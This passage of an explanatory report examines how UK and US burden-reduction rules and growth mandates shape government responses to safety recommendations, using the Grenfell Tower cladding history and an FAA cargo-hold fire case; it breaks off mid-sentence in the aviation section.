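# How governments respond to safety advice when they have promised to cut business burdens or raise competitiveness

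## What safety bodies can do, and how governments limit new rules

A safety body is a public organisation that investigates or tests for dangers and advises others on what to do about them. Some study accidents, some inspect workplaces or products, and since 2023 a few have tested advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They usually give their advice as recommendations, which are formal, recorded proposals that a named recipient take a specific action. Many of these bodies cannot make rules, so when their staff conclude that a danger calls for one, a minister or regulator decides whether to make it. That minister or regulator may also have promised to cut the cost of regulation, or may have an official duty to promote growth or a particular industry (a competitiveness mandate).

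Governments often promise to reduce the cost of regulation to business. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor, counted at least ten cross-government programmes with this aim since 2005 (*Regulating for growth*, 2026). In the United States, President Trump told agencies in 2017 to find two existing rules to repeal for every new one, and in 2025 he raised the number to ten. These are burden-reduction rules, meaning standing government rules that limit or offset the cost of new regulation to business. If a safety recommendation needs a new regulation, that regulation has to satisfy these rules.

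### The powers of different safety bodies

Accident investigators, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, find out why a crash, fire or explosion happened. They can usually enter the site, take wreckage and require witnesses to talk. They can recommend changes in a report, but they cannot order anyone to make them.

Regulators license, inspect and punish. Many also write binding rules, though in Britain ministers normally make the regulations that a body such as the Health and Safety Executive then enforces. A regulator can therefore both receive recommendations from investigators and send its own to ministers.

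Expert committees of scientists, engineers or people from the trade advise a minister. They rarely have their own investigators, and the minister often chooses both the members and the questions. AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test advanced AI systems and inform policy. They rely largely on companies' voluntary cooperation for access to unreleased systems and generally have no power to stop a release. Much of their advice concerns harm that has not yet happened, so unlike accident investigators, they often have only a test result and an argument about what it implies.

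### Five responses, and suppression

Suppose a passenger ferry floods and sinks, and the investigators recommend that the transport ministry require flood alarms on every ferry. The ministry can adopt the recommendation. It can dilute it by requiring alarms only on new ferries, or by issuing guidance that owners can ignore. It can defer a decision by promising to consider alarms when it next revises its ferry rules. It can decline and give reasons, such as an estimate that the alarms would cost more than they are worth. Or it can leave the recommendation unanswered.

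In practice, deferring a recommendation without setting a date can block it for as long as refusing it would, and nobody has to defend the decision. A refusal with reasons at least gives investigators something to check and dispute. Some laws require recipients to respond to recommendations, and some allow a safety body to publish its advice without a minister's consent.

Advisory suppression means preventing a safety body from giving, completing or publishing its advice. For example, a minister might have the ferry recommendation struck out of the draft, hold back the report, or close the investigation before it reaches a finding. Unlike the five responses, suppression removes the advice that outsiders need to judge whether the ministry was right to act as it did. A budget cut can be hard to classify because it may be an ordinary saving or a way of silencing a critic, and only evidence about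 motive or timing can show which.

### Offsets in Britain

Under Britain's one-in, one-out rule, which ran from 2011 to 2013, a department that wanted a regulation imposing a cost on business had to remove burdens of equal value. From January 2013, departments had to find two pounds of savings for every pound of net cost that new measures imposed on business, according to the UK Government's *Better Regulation Framework Manual* (2013). A one-in, three-out rule followed in 2016.

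Officials scored each measure by its equivalent annual net cost to business, which spreads all of its costs over the years in which it applies:

annual net cost = present value of net costs to business ÷ annuity rate

annuity rate = ((1 + r) ÷ r) × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + r)^t)

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years, normally ten. At the Treasury's standard rate of 3.5%, the annuity rate over ten years is about 8.6. A rule that costs firms £86 million at once and nothing afterwards therefore scores about £10 million a year, the same as a rule that costs them £10 million every year for a decade. An independent panel, the Regulatory Policy Committee, checked the figures, and a cabinet sub-committee enforced the limit on new rules.

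Under one-in, two-out, a department that introduced a safety rule costing firms £10 million a year had to cut business costs by £20 million a year elsewhere. The requirement was the same whether the rule would save five lives or five hundred, because officials scored only direct effects on business. The department also couldn't earn credit from another safety rule that saved firms money, because only deregulatory measures counted as savings.

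The government also set overall targets alongside these offsets. The business impact target, which ran from 2015 to 2023, initially aimed to cut the burden on business by £10 billion over a Parliament. The National Audit Office puts the reduction for 2015–2017 at £6.6 billion. From December 2019 the government aimed only to keep the burden unchanged, but by August 2023 new regulations had added £17 billion a year in net direct costs, so the target was a weak restraint. It also left out some of the largest costs, including the National Living Wage, and the auditors thought such large exclusions may have damaged its credibility.

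The current target, announced in March 2025, is narrower. Ministers want to cut the administrative burden by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year, before the end of the Parliament, and in November 2026 they appointed William Sargent to chair a restored Better Regulation Executive to oversee the work, according to Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026). "Administrative burden" means the extra cost of showing that one has complied. For a landlord, this includes the cost of producing an energy certificate but not the cost of insulating the building. If a rule required alarms on ferries, the target would therefore count the cost of the paperwork but almost none of the cost of the alarms.

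### Offsets and budgets in the United States

The American orders limit the number of rules as well as their cost. In its *Guidance Implementing Executive Order 13771* (2017), the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to take two deregulatory actions for each significant new regulation and to offset its full cost. A safety rule costing $10 million a year would have needed two repeals or revisions that together saved at least that much, whereas Britain would have required £20 million of savings for a £10 million rule. From fiscal year 2018, each agency was also to have a regulatory budget, which capped the total cost it could add in a year. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

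The ten-for-one order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), is stricter than the 2017 order in three respects. Agencies must identify ten rules for repeal for each new one, instead of two. The total cost of all their new rules for fiscal 2025, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero", whereas the 2017 order required only that it not exceed zero in the first year. The new order also covers independent regulatory agencies, which the earlier order left out. Regulatory budgets return from fiscal 2026 and, as under the 2017 order, the budget director can set an agency's annual allowance below zero. With an allowance of minus $100 million, an agency that wants a safety rule costing $40 million must find $140 million of savings.

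How tightly such limits bind is disputed. OIRA, the White House regulatory office, reported 646 deregulatory actions against 5 significant regulatory ones, a ratio of 129 to 1, and savings of $211.8 billion in *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found much less deregulation than these figures suggest. OIRA had counted every deregulatory action but only the significant regulatory ones. Of the 646, 428 were guidance documents, letters and internal papers, and many of the rest removed obsolete text, such as tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier. The Treasury accounted for 61% of the claimed savings but repealed no regulations through rulemaking. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* later counted only significant actions of both kinds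 and found 59 deregulatory and 28 regulatory ones in the first half of 2026, a ratio of about two to one.

If repealing obsolete requirements counts as an offset, an agency with many of them can easily offset a new safety rule. Agencies may also bank surplus savings for later years. A whole cabinet department counts as one agency, so an office with nothing to repeal can use offsets from other offices in its department. A small independent regulator has no such offices, so it needs the budget director's agreement to use another agency's credits.

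The number of new rules did fall, however. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 43 economically significant final rules in 2025, down from 129 in 2024. The 2024 figure includes the usual rush at the end of a presidency, so first years are a fairer comparison. There were 70 such rules in Biden's first year, 54 in Obama's, and 23 in the first year of Trump's first term, when two-for-one was new. Offsets alone cannot explain these differences, because a president who dislikes regulation would issue fewer rules anyway. For a safety body whose recommendation needs a new rule, the drop in new rules matters more than the offset ratio.

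### The growth duty

Britain also imposes duties directly on regulators. Section 108 of the UK Parliament's *Deregulation Act 2015* requires specified regulators to "have regard to the desirability of promoting economic growth", and in particular to act only when needed and in proportion. The duty took effect in March 2017. It covers most national regulators, but the Department for Business and Trade explains in *Growth Duty* that it does not cover local authorities or fire and rescue authorities.

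A duty to "have regard to" growth requires a regulator to consider growth but allows it to decide that safety outweighs it. Even so, 71% of the 56 regulators that answered a National Audit Office survey said they had done something differently because of the duty. Of the 40 that described their changes, 60% had discussed the duty at board level and 35% had altered their decision-making criteria or internal reporting. The auditors did not examine whether any of these changes affected a safety decision.

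Ministers intend to go further with the Regulating for Growth Bill, which they announced in May 2026. The bill would give regulators a clear statutory mandate to prioritise growth, and City AM's *Ministers to be handed 'statutory powers' to steer regulator's growth agenda* includes the Health and Safety Executive among its examples of these regulators. The bill would also give legal backing to ministers' "steers" to regulators, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Regulation Action Plan progress report July 2026* (2026).

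### Which rules exempt safety

Hardly any of these limits on new rules exempt safety as such. The closest thing in Britain is an exclusion for building safety. Officials kept it for the business impact target in the UK Government's *Better regulation guidance*, and ministers have repeated it for the 25% target. In the US, the emergency provision in OMB's *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (2025) has nearly the same wording as the 2017 provision.

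| Burden-reduction rule | Treatment of safety measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One-in, two-out (Britain, 2013–2016) | No general exemption. Civil emergencies, systemic financial risk, minimum EU requirements and rules lasting up to 12 months were exempt; ministers could waive single cases | UK Government |
| Business impact target (Britain, 2015–2023) | Later exclusion for the safety of people in buildings | UK Government |
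| 25% administrative target (Britain, 2025 on) | Building safety regulations excluded | National Audit Office |
| Two-for-one (US, 2017–2021) | Health and safety emergencies usually got more time, and still needed offsets | OMB |
| Ten-for-one (US, 2025 on) | The same; full exemption for military, security, foreign affairs and immigration rules | OMB |

The EU exemption was broader than it looks, because much British law on workplaces and products then came from Brussels. Purely domestic safety rules had no such exemption. Both British exclusions for building safety date from after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, so they protect measures against a danger that had already killed people. American agencies have one further protection, since the orders apply only as far as the law permits. If a statute forbids an agency to consider cost when it sets a standard, the agency must still set the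 standard and then look for offsets among its other rules.

### The cost–benefit test

A separate and older test does count lives. It requires a rule's expected benefits to justify its costs in money terms:

(lives saved per year × value of a statistical life) + other yearly benefits ≥ yearly cost

The value of a statistical life is the sum officials use to put a monetary value on a small reduction in many people's risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay £20 to reduce their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2 million to prevent, on average, one death. The value of a statistical life in this example is £2 million, which is not an estimate of what any particular person is worth.

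If the £10 million safety rule saves eight lives a year, valued at £2 million each, and prevents £1 million of property damage, its benefits are £17 million and exceed its costs by £7 million. One-in, two-out would still have required £20 million of cuts. Both tests apply, and OMB has told agencies that the ten-for-one order does not change how they weigh benefits. It has also told them to keep classifying costs and benefits as they usually do. If an agency has always counted the medical bills that a safety rule avoids as a benefit, it cannot use those savings to reduce the cost it must offset.

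Critics of the 2017 order made this gap their main legal argument. In Earthjustice's *Amended complaint*, the plaintiffs argued that no statute lets an agency withhold or delay a rule against a known harm until it has found other rules to rescind. A federal judge ended the case in 2019 without ruling on that argument, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the order injured them.

### The case for limits

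The best argument for burden-reduction rules is about incentives inside government. Kingman and Vadera (2026) point out in *Taming Leviathan* that a department pays for its spending out of a budget but pays nothing for its regulations, whose costs fall on businesses, consumers and public services. Pressure to regulate is constant, and requirements that each look affordable alone accumulate. According to survey figures in the paper, the smallest firms spend around eighteen times as much time per employee on compliance as medium-sized firms. Requiring a department to offset the cost of new rules by cutting existing ones limits the costs it can impose on others, much as a budget limits its spending.

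This argument is a fair criticism of safety bodies. An accident investigator's job is to prevent the next accident of the same kind, and few have to consider whether the money spent on their recommendations would save more lives elsewhere. A costly rule can do harm if it raises the price of a safe form of transport and passengers switch to a more dangerous one. The cost–benefit test should screen out individual bad rules, but it doesn't account for the total burden of all rules combined.

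This does not mean that the offset should ignore benefits. The Regulatory Policy Committee, in its *RPC response to BRF consultation* (2021), thought that offsetting can "force hard decisions", but warned that a government with other commitments will face pressure to grant exemptions that undermine it. The UK Government recorded in *Reforming the framework for better regulation* that most respondents to the same round of reform opposed bringing back one-in, X-out. Kingman and Vadera would nonetheless extend control from paperwork to the substance of regulation, keeping the total cost of regulation at or below its July 2024 level. The limit would then cover the ferry alarms as well as their certificates.

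### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or many. A typical safety rule puts its costs on a few firms, which know what they will pay and can object through a trade association. Its benefits are spread thinly over the public. Passengers saved by a flood alarm, for example, never learn that they would have drowned, so they don't lobby ministers for such rules. Wilson expected these measures to pass only when a campaigner or politician could rouse the public, often with the help of a scandal or disaster.

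This seems to contradict Kingman and Vadera, who say the costs are dispersed. Both accounts can be right about different rules. A reporting requirement that takes every small firm an hour a month spreads the burden across many firms and meets little organised opposition. Wilson's account fits better in industries with a few large suppliers, such as those that make sprinklers, aircraft parts and AI models.

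In 1971, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which later writers call regulatory capture. The danger is clearest when a regulator has a dual mandate to promote an industry and keep it safe. In its *Smarter regulation growth duty consultation* response, Sustainability First raised a related concern that extending the growth duty to the water and energy regulators might strengthen industry interests at the expense of consumers and the environment. But capture does not always mean fewer rules. Established firms sometimes defend regulations because compliance costs can keep new competitors out.

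### Routes from a mandate to the advice

A promise to cut burdens or promote an industry could affect safety advice in at least five ways, and they leave very different traces.

- Offsets raise the price of adopting a recommendation. The department must find something to repeal, and a search that fails or drags on will look from outside like deferral.

- Officials can demand more proof for a new rule than for a repeal. If they accept only half of the eight lives in the example above, benefits fall to £9 million and the rule fails. For rare disasters that estimate is mostly judgement. The discount rate matters too. The 2025 order restored a 2003 manual on cost–benefit analysis, with rates of 3% and 7%, in place of a 2023 edition that used 2%; at 7%, a benefit of $1 million in 30 years' time is worth about $131,000 today, against $552,000 at 2%. Repeals meanwhile got an easier path. With OMB's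 *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions*, a memo of October 2025, the White House presumed them exempt from certain consultation and analysis, as the National Law Review summarised it.

- Control of the agenda can stop a rule before anyone argues about its merits. Under the ten-for-one order an agency needs the budget director's approval to add a regulation to the government's published agenda, and normally cannot issue one that is missing from it. Since April 2025 independent agencies, too, have had to send drafts to the White House before publication, under OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

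- Staff cuts leave the rules standing and reduce the number of people who check them or notice new dangers. Fire safety audits of non-domestic buildings in Britain fell by more than 40% after 2010, according to Progressive Britain's *Rebuilding the Regulatory Ecosystem* (2023). The think tank, which is close to the Labour Party, blames tight resources for falling enforcement in general. Austerity would have squeezed those budgets with or without a deregulation policy.

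- Officials may censor themselves. Someone who expects a minister to refuse a rule may recommend guidance instead, or nothing. Vague instructions make this more likely. Britain's government has told regulators to be less averse to risk, yet the Public Accounts Committee, in *Merging of regulators should be considered as businesses struggle with complexity*, found in 2026 that the Treasury does not know what risks it expects them to take. A House of Lords committee asked ministers the month before to give regulators political cover where they want more risk, in the Industry and Regulators Committee's *"Time to act" if regulation is going to help deliver growth*. Without either, each official has to guess. A recommendation that nobody wrote appears in no count of accepted and rejected advice, and usually only internal papers or later testimony can bring it to light.

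## Fire safety in British tower blocks before Grenfell

On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, spread to the outside wall and engulfed almost the whole building within a few hours, killing 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Since 1999 a committee of MPs, a coroner and a parliamentary group had each pressed the department in charge of building rules to change or clarify its guidance on outside walls, but none of them could change it themselves.

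The Grenfell Tower Inquiry collected the department's emails and questioned its officials and ministers, so its final report (2024) shows both what officials proposed and what they believed they could propose.

### What the guidance said about outside walls

The building regulations required only that outside walls adequately resist the spread of fire. The detail was in Approved Document B, the department's guidance on fire safety. Builders did not have to follow it, but under the Building Act 1984 anyone accused of breaking the regulations could cite compliance with the guidance in their defence. Designers, contractors and building inspectors came to treat it as a set of rules.

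The guidance said that the outside walls of tall buildings should have a "Class 0" surface. This was a rating for internal linings, and it relied mainly on two small laboratory tests, which measure how flame spreads over a surface and how much a material feeds a fire. Neither measures whether a material is combustible. In the 1970s the regulations had made clear that a surface bonded to another material had to pass the tests together with it. The 1985 guidance left that out, so a reader could conclude that a panel with a metal face and a plastic core qualified. Anthony Burd, a former official, could not tell the inquiry why anyone had thought the rating suitable for outside walls.

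From 1992 the guidance warned that combustible cladding might be dangerous on a tall building even if its surface met the standard. The 2006 edition still mentioned the danger of combustible materials, but no longer said that a compliant surface might not be enough. Builders could comply either by using a Class 0 surface (or its European alternative) above 18 metres, with insulation of limited combustibility, or by showing that the complete wall had passed a large-scale fire test.

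Brian Martin, the official later in day-to-day charge of the document, had also added the word "filler" to the paragraph on insulation. Inside Housing's *‘Complacent’ government ‘well aware’ of cladding risks before Grenfell fire* reports that he has since said this ruled out panels with plastic cores. But the paragraph's heading and text were about insulation, so a builder choosing panels had little reason to read it that way.

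### Warnings from 1991 to 2009

Fire climbed the Class 0 cladding at Knowsley Heights, a tower block on Merseyside, in 1991. Another cladding fire killed one person in Irvine, Scotland, in 1999. In December of that year, a House of Commons select committee that had taken up the subject warned that it should not take a fatal fire to make the government act. It recommended replacing the existing requirements for cladding with a new large-scale test, which would have ended the reliance on Class 0. The department added the test to its guidance in 2000 as an alternative but kept Class 0. This weakened the recommendation, because a manufacturer whose panels would fail the large-scale test could still use the small-scale tests for Class 0.

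In 2001 the government paid for a large-scale test of aluminium panels with polyethylene cores, the type later used on Grenfell Tower. The fire was so severe that the testers stopped the test in under six minutes. The government did not warn the construction industry, find out how many buildings had such panels, or publish the result. Inside Housing reported that the inquiry concluded officials had shelved and forgotten the test rather than deliberately suppressed it.

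The Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory privatised in 1997, had run the test but did not clearly tell the department how dangerous the panels were. It also investigated real fires for the department, under a contract that prohibited it from recommending policy changes. That clause comes closest to advisory suppression in this case, because the Establishment's experts knew the most about how cladding burned.

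In July 2009, a fire at Lakanal House in south London killed six people. The block had composite panels under its bedroom windows, and the fire spread downwards as well as up. Eleven days later Martin wrote that he did not think the guidance needed changing. By the end of the month he had told the laboratory that its staff need not visit the building again, although they had not yet worked out how the fire had spread.

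The police and the London Fire Brigade then had the laboratory test some of the panels. These burned so badly that staff feared a second type of test would damage their equipment. In December the brigade's commissioner suggested that the government advise housing providers across the country to check their panels. The department wrote to councils to remind them of the guidance but did not ask for any checks. This happened under a Labour government, more than a year before one-in, one-out began.

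### What the coroner asked for

At the Lakanal House inquests in early 2013, an expert witness gave three different answers about how fire-resistant the panels had to be. The coroner called the guidance "impenetrable". The jury found that the panels were not Class 0, but also that Class 0 panels would not have stopped the fire from spreading to a second flat.

On 28 March 2013 the coroner wrote to Eric Pickles, the Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government. Her letter also covered firefighting, fire risk assessments and sprinklers. On building rules, she recommended that his department review Approved Document B to ensure that it:

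- gave clear guidance on the requirement for outside walls, particularly on the spread of fire over the outside of a building and on when to consider whether new work might reduce existing fire protection;
- used words and a format that the wide range of people who build, maintain and refurbish buildings could understand, including those without specialist knowledge;
- helped people who maintain or refurbish older housing.

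The coroner did not ask the department to abolish Class 0 or ban combustible cladding. The inquiry panel thought that any attentive official should have seen that she doubted the substance of the guidance as well as its wording. This interpretation reads a lot into a letter that is mostly about clarity. But reviewing the passage on outside walls would have given the department a chance to reconsider Class 0, and the coroner had specifically mentioned the refurbishment of older blocks, which included Grenfell Tower.

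### How the burden-reduction programme reached the officials

In April 2011 the Prime Minister, David Cameron, told all ministers that they were personally accountable for the number of regulations in their departments. The head of the civil service wrote to the top official in each department with a similar message. According to *Passive Subjects or Custodians of the Free Market* (Na'eem, 2026), the government described the "main point" of its one-in, one-out policy as making departments hesitate to regulate.

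By the time the coroner wrote, one-in, two-out had replaced one-in, one-out. The definition of a regulation included guidance if ignoring it could lead someone to break the law, and officials understood this to cover Approved Document B. They also believed that even a simpler version would count as a cost, because firms would have to spend time learning it.

Four officials described the effect to the inquiry. Burd, head of technical policy until the end of 2013, said his team spent an inordinate amount of time looking for things to deregulate. His successor, Richard Harral, described a general view in government that regulation was bad. Bob Ledsome, the deputy director above them, said nobody considered asking for an exemption. Martin felt that putting more resources into fire protection went against government policy. He said that after the 2015 election, even an answer to a frequently asked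 question on the department's website needed political approval.

### A review that never began

Martin drafted the advice on how to answer the coroner. He attributed much of her criticism to confusion at the inquests, and recommended a full review of the fire rules, leading to a new edition in 2016 or 2017. He did not offer ministers a quicker review of only the guidance on outside walls, which was closer to what she had asked for. The version for Pickles added that a full review would disrupt the construction industry. Martin accepted that someone might have added this to please a department committed to deregulation.

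Pickles replied to the coroner on 20 May 2013 and promised the new edition on that timetable, but did not say which of her recommendations he accepted. The department itself was unsure whether it had accepted the first one, on outside walls. Pickles believed that he had accepted it. Martin sent another minister a paper in 2014 stating that the department had rejected it, and Ledsome thought that the department had neither accepted nor rejected it.

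The Housing Standards Review, which came out of the government's campaign to cut red tape, then displaced work on the guidance and took up much of the team's time until March 2015. That summer Ledsome and Harral proposed merging the fire review into a wider review of building rules. They hoped ministers would be more likely to agree if cuts in one area offset any extra regulation in another. Harral said officials felt they had no other option, because the policy made new regulations difficult even where lives were at stake. This is the clearest evidence in the case that offsets delayed a safety recommendation.

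The expected completion dates moved as follows:

| Date of estimate | Expected completion |
|---|---|
| May 2013 | New edition in 2016 or 2017 |
| March 2015 | Review to continue throughout 2018 |
| September 2015 | Simpler guidance by October 2017; technical review by October 2019 |
| April 2016 | Revised guidance by mid-2018; revised regulations in 2019 |

In their advice of 2015 and 2016, officials did not tell ministers that the new dates broke the promise to the coroner. The review could not start until ministers approved a discussion paper, which was due in June 2015. A final draft reached them in March 2017. The housing minister, Gavin Barwell, approved it in April, but Ledsome and Harral said nobody told them, and then a general election intervened. The paper was still unpublished at the time of the Grenfell Tower fire.

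The department took even longer to publish seven research reports it had commissioned for the review. The researchers delivered them in February 2015, and the department published them in February 2019. None of them dealt with fire spreading over outside walls, although Pickles had assumed they did.

### The parliamentary group's letters

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fire Safety, an informal group of MPs and peers, wrote to the department at least 14 times between March 2014 and April 2017. Its members warned about reliance on Class 0, the growing use of combustible materials and the danger to life if the review took too long.

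In August 2014 they proposed three amendments to the guidance and set out the history of Class 0 in detail. The minister, Stephen Williams, replied that he had neither seen nor heard anything to suggest that specific changes were urgent. Martin, who had drafted the reply, told the inquiry that none of the proposed changes fitted government policy. Officials had never advised Williams on any change beyond simpler wording, so he rejected the proposals without advice on their merits.

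His successor, James Wharton, met the group and asked officials about flammable materials. They told him the review would deal with the matter. Stanley (2022), in *Grenfell Tower*, reproduces evidence in which Barwell said that the group had written to him seven times and that he had seen only three of the letters. In private, officials were dismissive. Martin wrote to a colleague in November 2014 that they would change the document "when we're ready". Days after the fire, a senior official reviewed the correspondence and called the department's handling of it "appalling".

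### The dispute over Pickles's evidence

The inquiry concluded that deregulation "dominated the department's thinking" in the years after Lakanal House, so much that officials and ministers ignored, delayed or disregarded even matters of life and death. But Lord Pickles said that the policy had never covered building safety rules and that it would have been "ludicrous" for officials to think it did. He blamed Martin for making political assumptions, and more senior officials for not telling ministers about the pressure.

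Some evidence supported Pickles. In 2012 ministers had kept the Fire Safety Order, the main law on managing fire risks in buildings, out of the red tape campaign. The Housing Standards Review had also left safety standards alone. But these exclusions only protected existing rules from cuts, and a new rule still needed an offset. The Fire Safety Order is also separate from the Building Regulations, and the panel thought Pickles had not understood the difference.

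The panel rejected Pickles's claim because the documents and his officials' evidence flatly contradicted it. In his own letters, he had asked the government's deregulation committees for clearance to change parts of the Building Regulations and the guidance. In May 2013, the month he answered the coroner, he rebuked the Welsh Government for requiring sprinklers in new homes, saying that this added to the regulatory burden on the housing market. Advice from May 2012 made clear that the Building Regulations were getting no special treatment. In its closing submission to the inquiry, the department conceded that the policy had left officials feeling unable to propose regulation.

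Other ministers disputed the policy's effect more than its scope. Wharton thought clearer guidance would have counted as less regulation. He had a point, since a document that is easier to use should save firms time every year once they have learned it. Officials assumed the policy would be an obstacle and did not test this by asking for an exemption. The panel acknowledged that it is impossible to know whether ministers would have granted one.

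None of the ministers appears to have refused to review the guidance. Pickles said that he had tried to bring the review forward, but the inquiry found no record of this and concluded that he had not pursued any objection. He and his successors approved the timetables that officials gave them. The pressure to deregulate mainly affected what officials chose to propose. Officials had some reason to expect resistance, because ministers did resist outright requests for regulation. The government refused to regulate the people who carry out fire risk assessments, and The Independent's *Deregulation drive meant safety concerns ‘ignored’ before Grenfell* reports that Brandon Lewis, then a junior minister, was reluctant in 2013 to create a national fire safety regulator.

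### How much deregulation explains

The Grenfell inquiry blamed both deregulation and officials. Na’eem objects that its report leaves unclear how the two interacted and criticises only deregulation policies introduced after 2010. In Na’eem's account, governments had been teaching civil servants to put markets first since 1979, and fire safety officials learned from long silences and delays from above that their work mattered only when it served that aim. Na’eem also argues that officials were not passive, since some who had the standing to challenge the policy used their technical authority to advance it.

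Martin's treatment of the parliamentary group supports this, since he invoked government policy against proposals that no minister had properly considered. Other evidence fits less well. In 2015, when colleagues asked for the unit cost of each regulation, he wrote sarcastically that this was "better than actually doing something I suppose". He had also dismissed the need for changes as early as 2009, before the policy existed. The panel attributed his advice on the coroner's letter to defensiveness and pride of authorship. The policy and his defensiveness probably reinforced each other, because the policy gave him a reason not to reopen his document that his superiors were unlikely to question.

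Staff cuts slowed all the division's work. In 2006 it had 14 construction professionals, and by 2015 it had five technical specialists and a wider range of duties. It could no longer hire consultants. Stanley, a former senior civil servant, says building regulations were not among the department's top 20 priorities. Stanley also quotes Harral as saying that exhaustion and stress made him ill twice in 2016. The cuts were a separate policy from deregulation, but deregulation took up much of the remaining staff's time.

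Overwork cannot explain everything, though. In late 2013 the Building Research Establishment told Martin that builders were increasingly asking what the guidance on outside walls meant. He met its staff in January 2014, and they probably discussed publishing a short clarification online, which could in some circumstances have avoided a formal review. No clarification appeared, and Martin did not tell his managers about the problem. By his own account, political control over such answers tightened only after the 2015 election.

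Manufacturers' dishonesty was another major cause. Arconic, which made the panels on Grenfell Tower, had test data from 2005 showing that they reacted very dangerously to fire when folded into cassettes, but it kept citing the better rating of the flat, riveted version. In 2014 Celotex, which made most of the insulation, added fire-resistant boards to a test wall to make sure it passed, and obtained a test report that didn't mention them. Clearer guidance would not have stopped a company from lying about its products, but the companies benefited from weak rules, and Arconic deliberately exploited countries where it thought regulation was lax, including Britain.

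The refurbishment of Grenfell Tower finished in mid-2016, so a new edition in 2016 or 2017 would probably have come too late for it even if the government had kept Pickles's promise. For this building, the delays after 2015 mattered less than the decision in spring 2013 to attempt a full review instead of a narrow one. The evidence that deregulation drove that decision is mixed. The line about disruption to industry suggests it did, but Martin's main explanation was that he and his colleagues thought the 2006 edition had already dealt with much of the problem. Deregulation's effect on the later delays is better documented, and those delays left the same guidance in force while builders put dangerous materials on other towers.

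### What the government accepted, and what it has done

After the fire, the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres, and later banned metal panels with plain polyethylene cores at any height. Parliament passed the Building Safety Act in 2022.

Ministers accepted all of the inquiry's findings in February 2025. Their formal response, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (UK Government, 2025), recorded that the government and other responsible bodies accepted 49 of the 58 recommendations in full and that the government accepted the other nine in principle. For example, the government agreed to create a single construction regulator but would not let it test and certify products, which it considered a conflict of interest. The government also promised a public record of inquiry recommendations.

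One of the inquiry's recommendations partly addresses how the department works under political pressure, though Na'eem complains that they do not address this. It calls for a Chief Construction Adviser, with staff and a budget, who would monitor the department's work on building rules and bring problems directly to the Secretary of State. Such an adviser could have told ministers what Martin and his managers did not. In September 2026 the government was still recruiting a permanent adviser and expected to appoint one by the end of the year.

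By September 2026, 30 of 61 recommendations were complete, according to the UK Government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). The 61 include three left over from the inquiry's first report. Some of the remaining recommendations need new legislation, and ministers expect to finish them all by the end of 2029. The Building Safety Regulator had moved out of the Health and Safety Executive to become the basis of the single regulator. The department was monitoring 4,697 residential buildings over 11 metres for unsafe cladding, and work had finished on 1,833 of them, or 39%. It estimated that it had yet to identify between a fifth and a third of the buildings it expected to include.

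The government has updated Approved Document B several times since 2017, but the review that the inquiry recommended is not finished. A consultation on further changes closed in July 2026 with more than 500 responses. The UK Government's *Progress report September 2026: the construction industry* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for recommendations, 14 years after the coroner's letter. The inquiry also recommended that every section of the guidance carry a warning that following it may not be enough to comply with the law. Work continues on that warning, which is broader than the one dropped in 2006.

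## The US aviation accident board and its regulator

Britain's housing department never settled whether it had accepted the Lakanal House coroner's recommendation on outside walls. Refusals are easier to examine in American aviation because the procedure is clearer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends its aviation recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that writes the safety rules for aircraft and airlines. The FAA must answer within 90 days, and the board then grades the answer. "Open—Acceptable Response" means the FAA is on its way to doing what the board asked. "Closed—Unacceptable Action" means the exchange has ended without the FAA doing what the board asked.

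The board's chairwoman, Homendy (2026), told senators in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the board is an independent agency. It does not have to weigh its advice against the cost to airlines, but the FAA's significant rules must pass the cost–benefit test, so FAA officials have to estimate how many accidents a rule would prevent.

Regulators sometimes cannot estimate the benefits of a safety recommendation. When the board wanted data recorders in smaller aircraft, the FAA replied in 2013 that it had "no way of estimating the number of lives that could be saved", according to The Air Current. A recorder saves lives only through what investigators learn from it after a crash. Nobody can quantify that benefit beforehand, which makes it easy to treat as zero.

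### Fire in the cargo hold

Many airliners of the 1980s carried baggage in what the FAA called Class D compartments, which had neither smoke detectors nor extinguishers. The compartment was nearly airtight, so a fire would in theory use up the oxygen and die down before it could burn through the lining. Regulators created the class in 1952 with small holds in mind. They required detectors at first but soon dropped the requirement, according to the FAA's *Revised Standards for Cargo or Baggage Compartments in Transport Category Airplanes* (1998). Manufacturers later built Class D holds as large as 1,630 cubic feet, which could contain enough air for an intense fire to burn through the lining.

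In 1980 a fire that probably began in such a hold killed all 301 people on a Saudi Arabian airliner at Riyadh. The NTSB asked the FAA to review the whole class. FAA researchers found in 1983 that the regulations did not ensure that linings would withstand a realistic fire. In 1986 the FAA required tougher linings and limited the size of the holds in new designs, but it rejected detectors, which the board had argued for during the consultation. Hall (1997), then the board's chairman, told Congress in *Testimony of Jim Hall, Chairman* that the board had nevertheless graded the result acceptable.

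Two years later, hydrogen peroxide leaked from a badly packed and undeclared shipment on an American Airlines flight to Nashville and started a fire in the hold. The cabin floor became hot and soft, but all 126 people on board got out after landing. In October 1988 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require both detectors and extinguishing systems in every Class D compartment.

The FAA said in January 1989 that it was considering a rule for the larger holds. In August 1993 it refused. The NTSB later summarised the letter in its report on the ValuJet crash, which is available as the FAA's *ValuJet592 Accident Report* (2022). The FAA gave two reasons:

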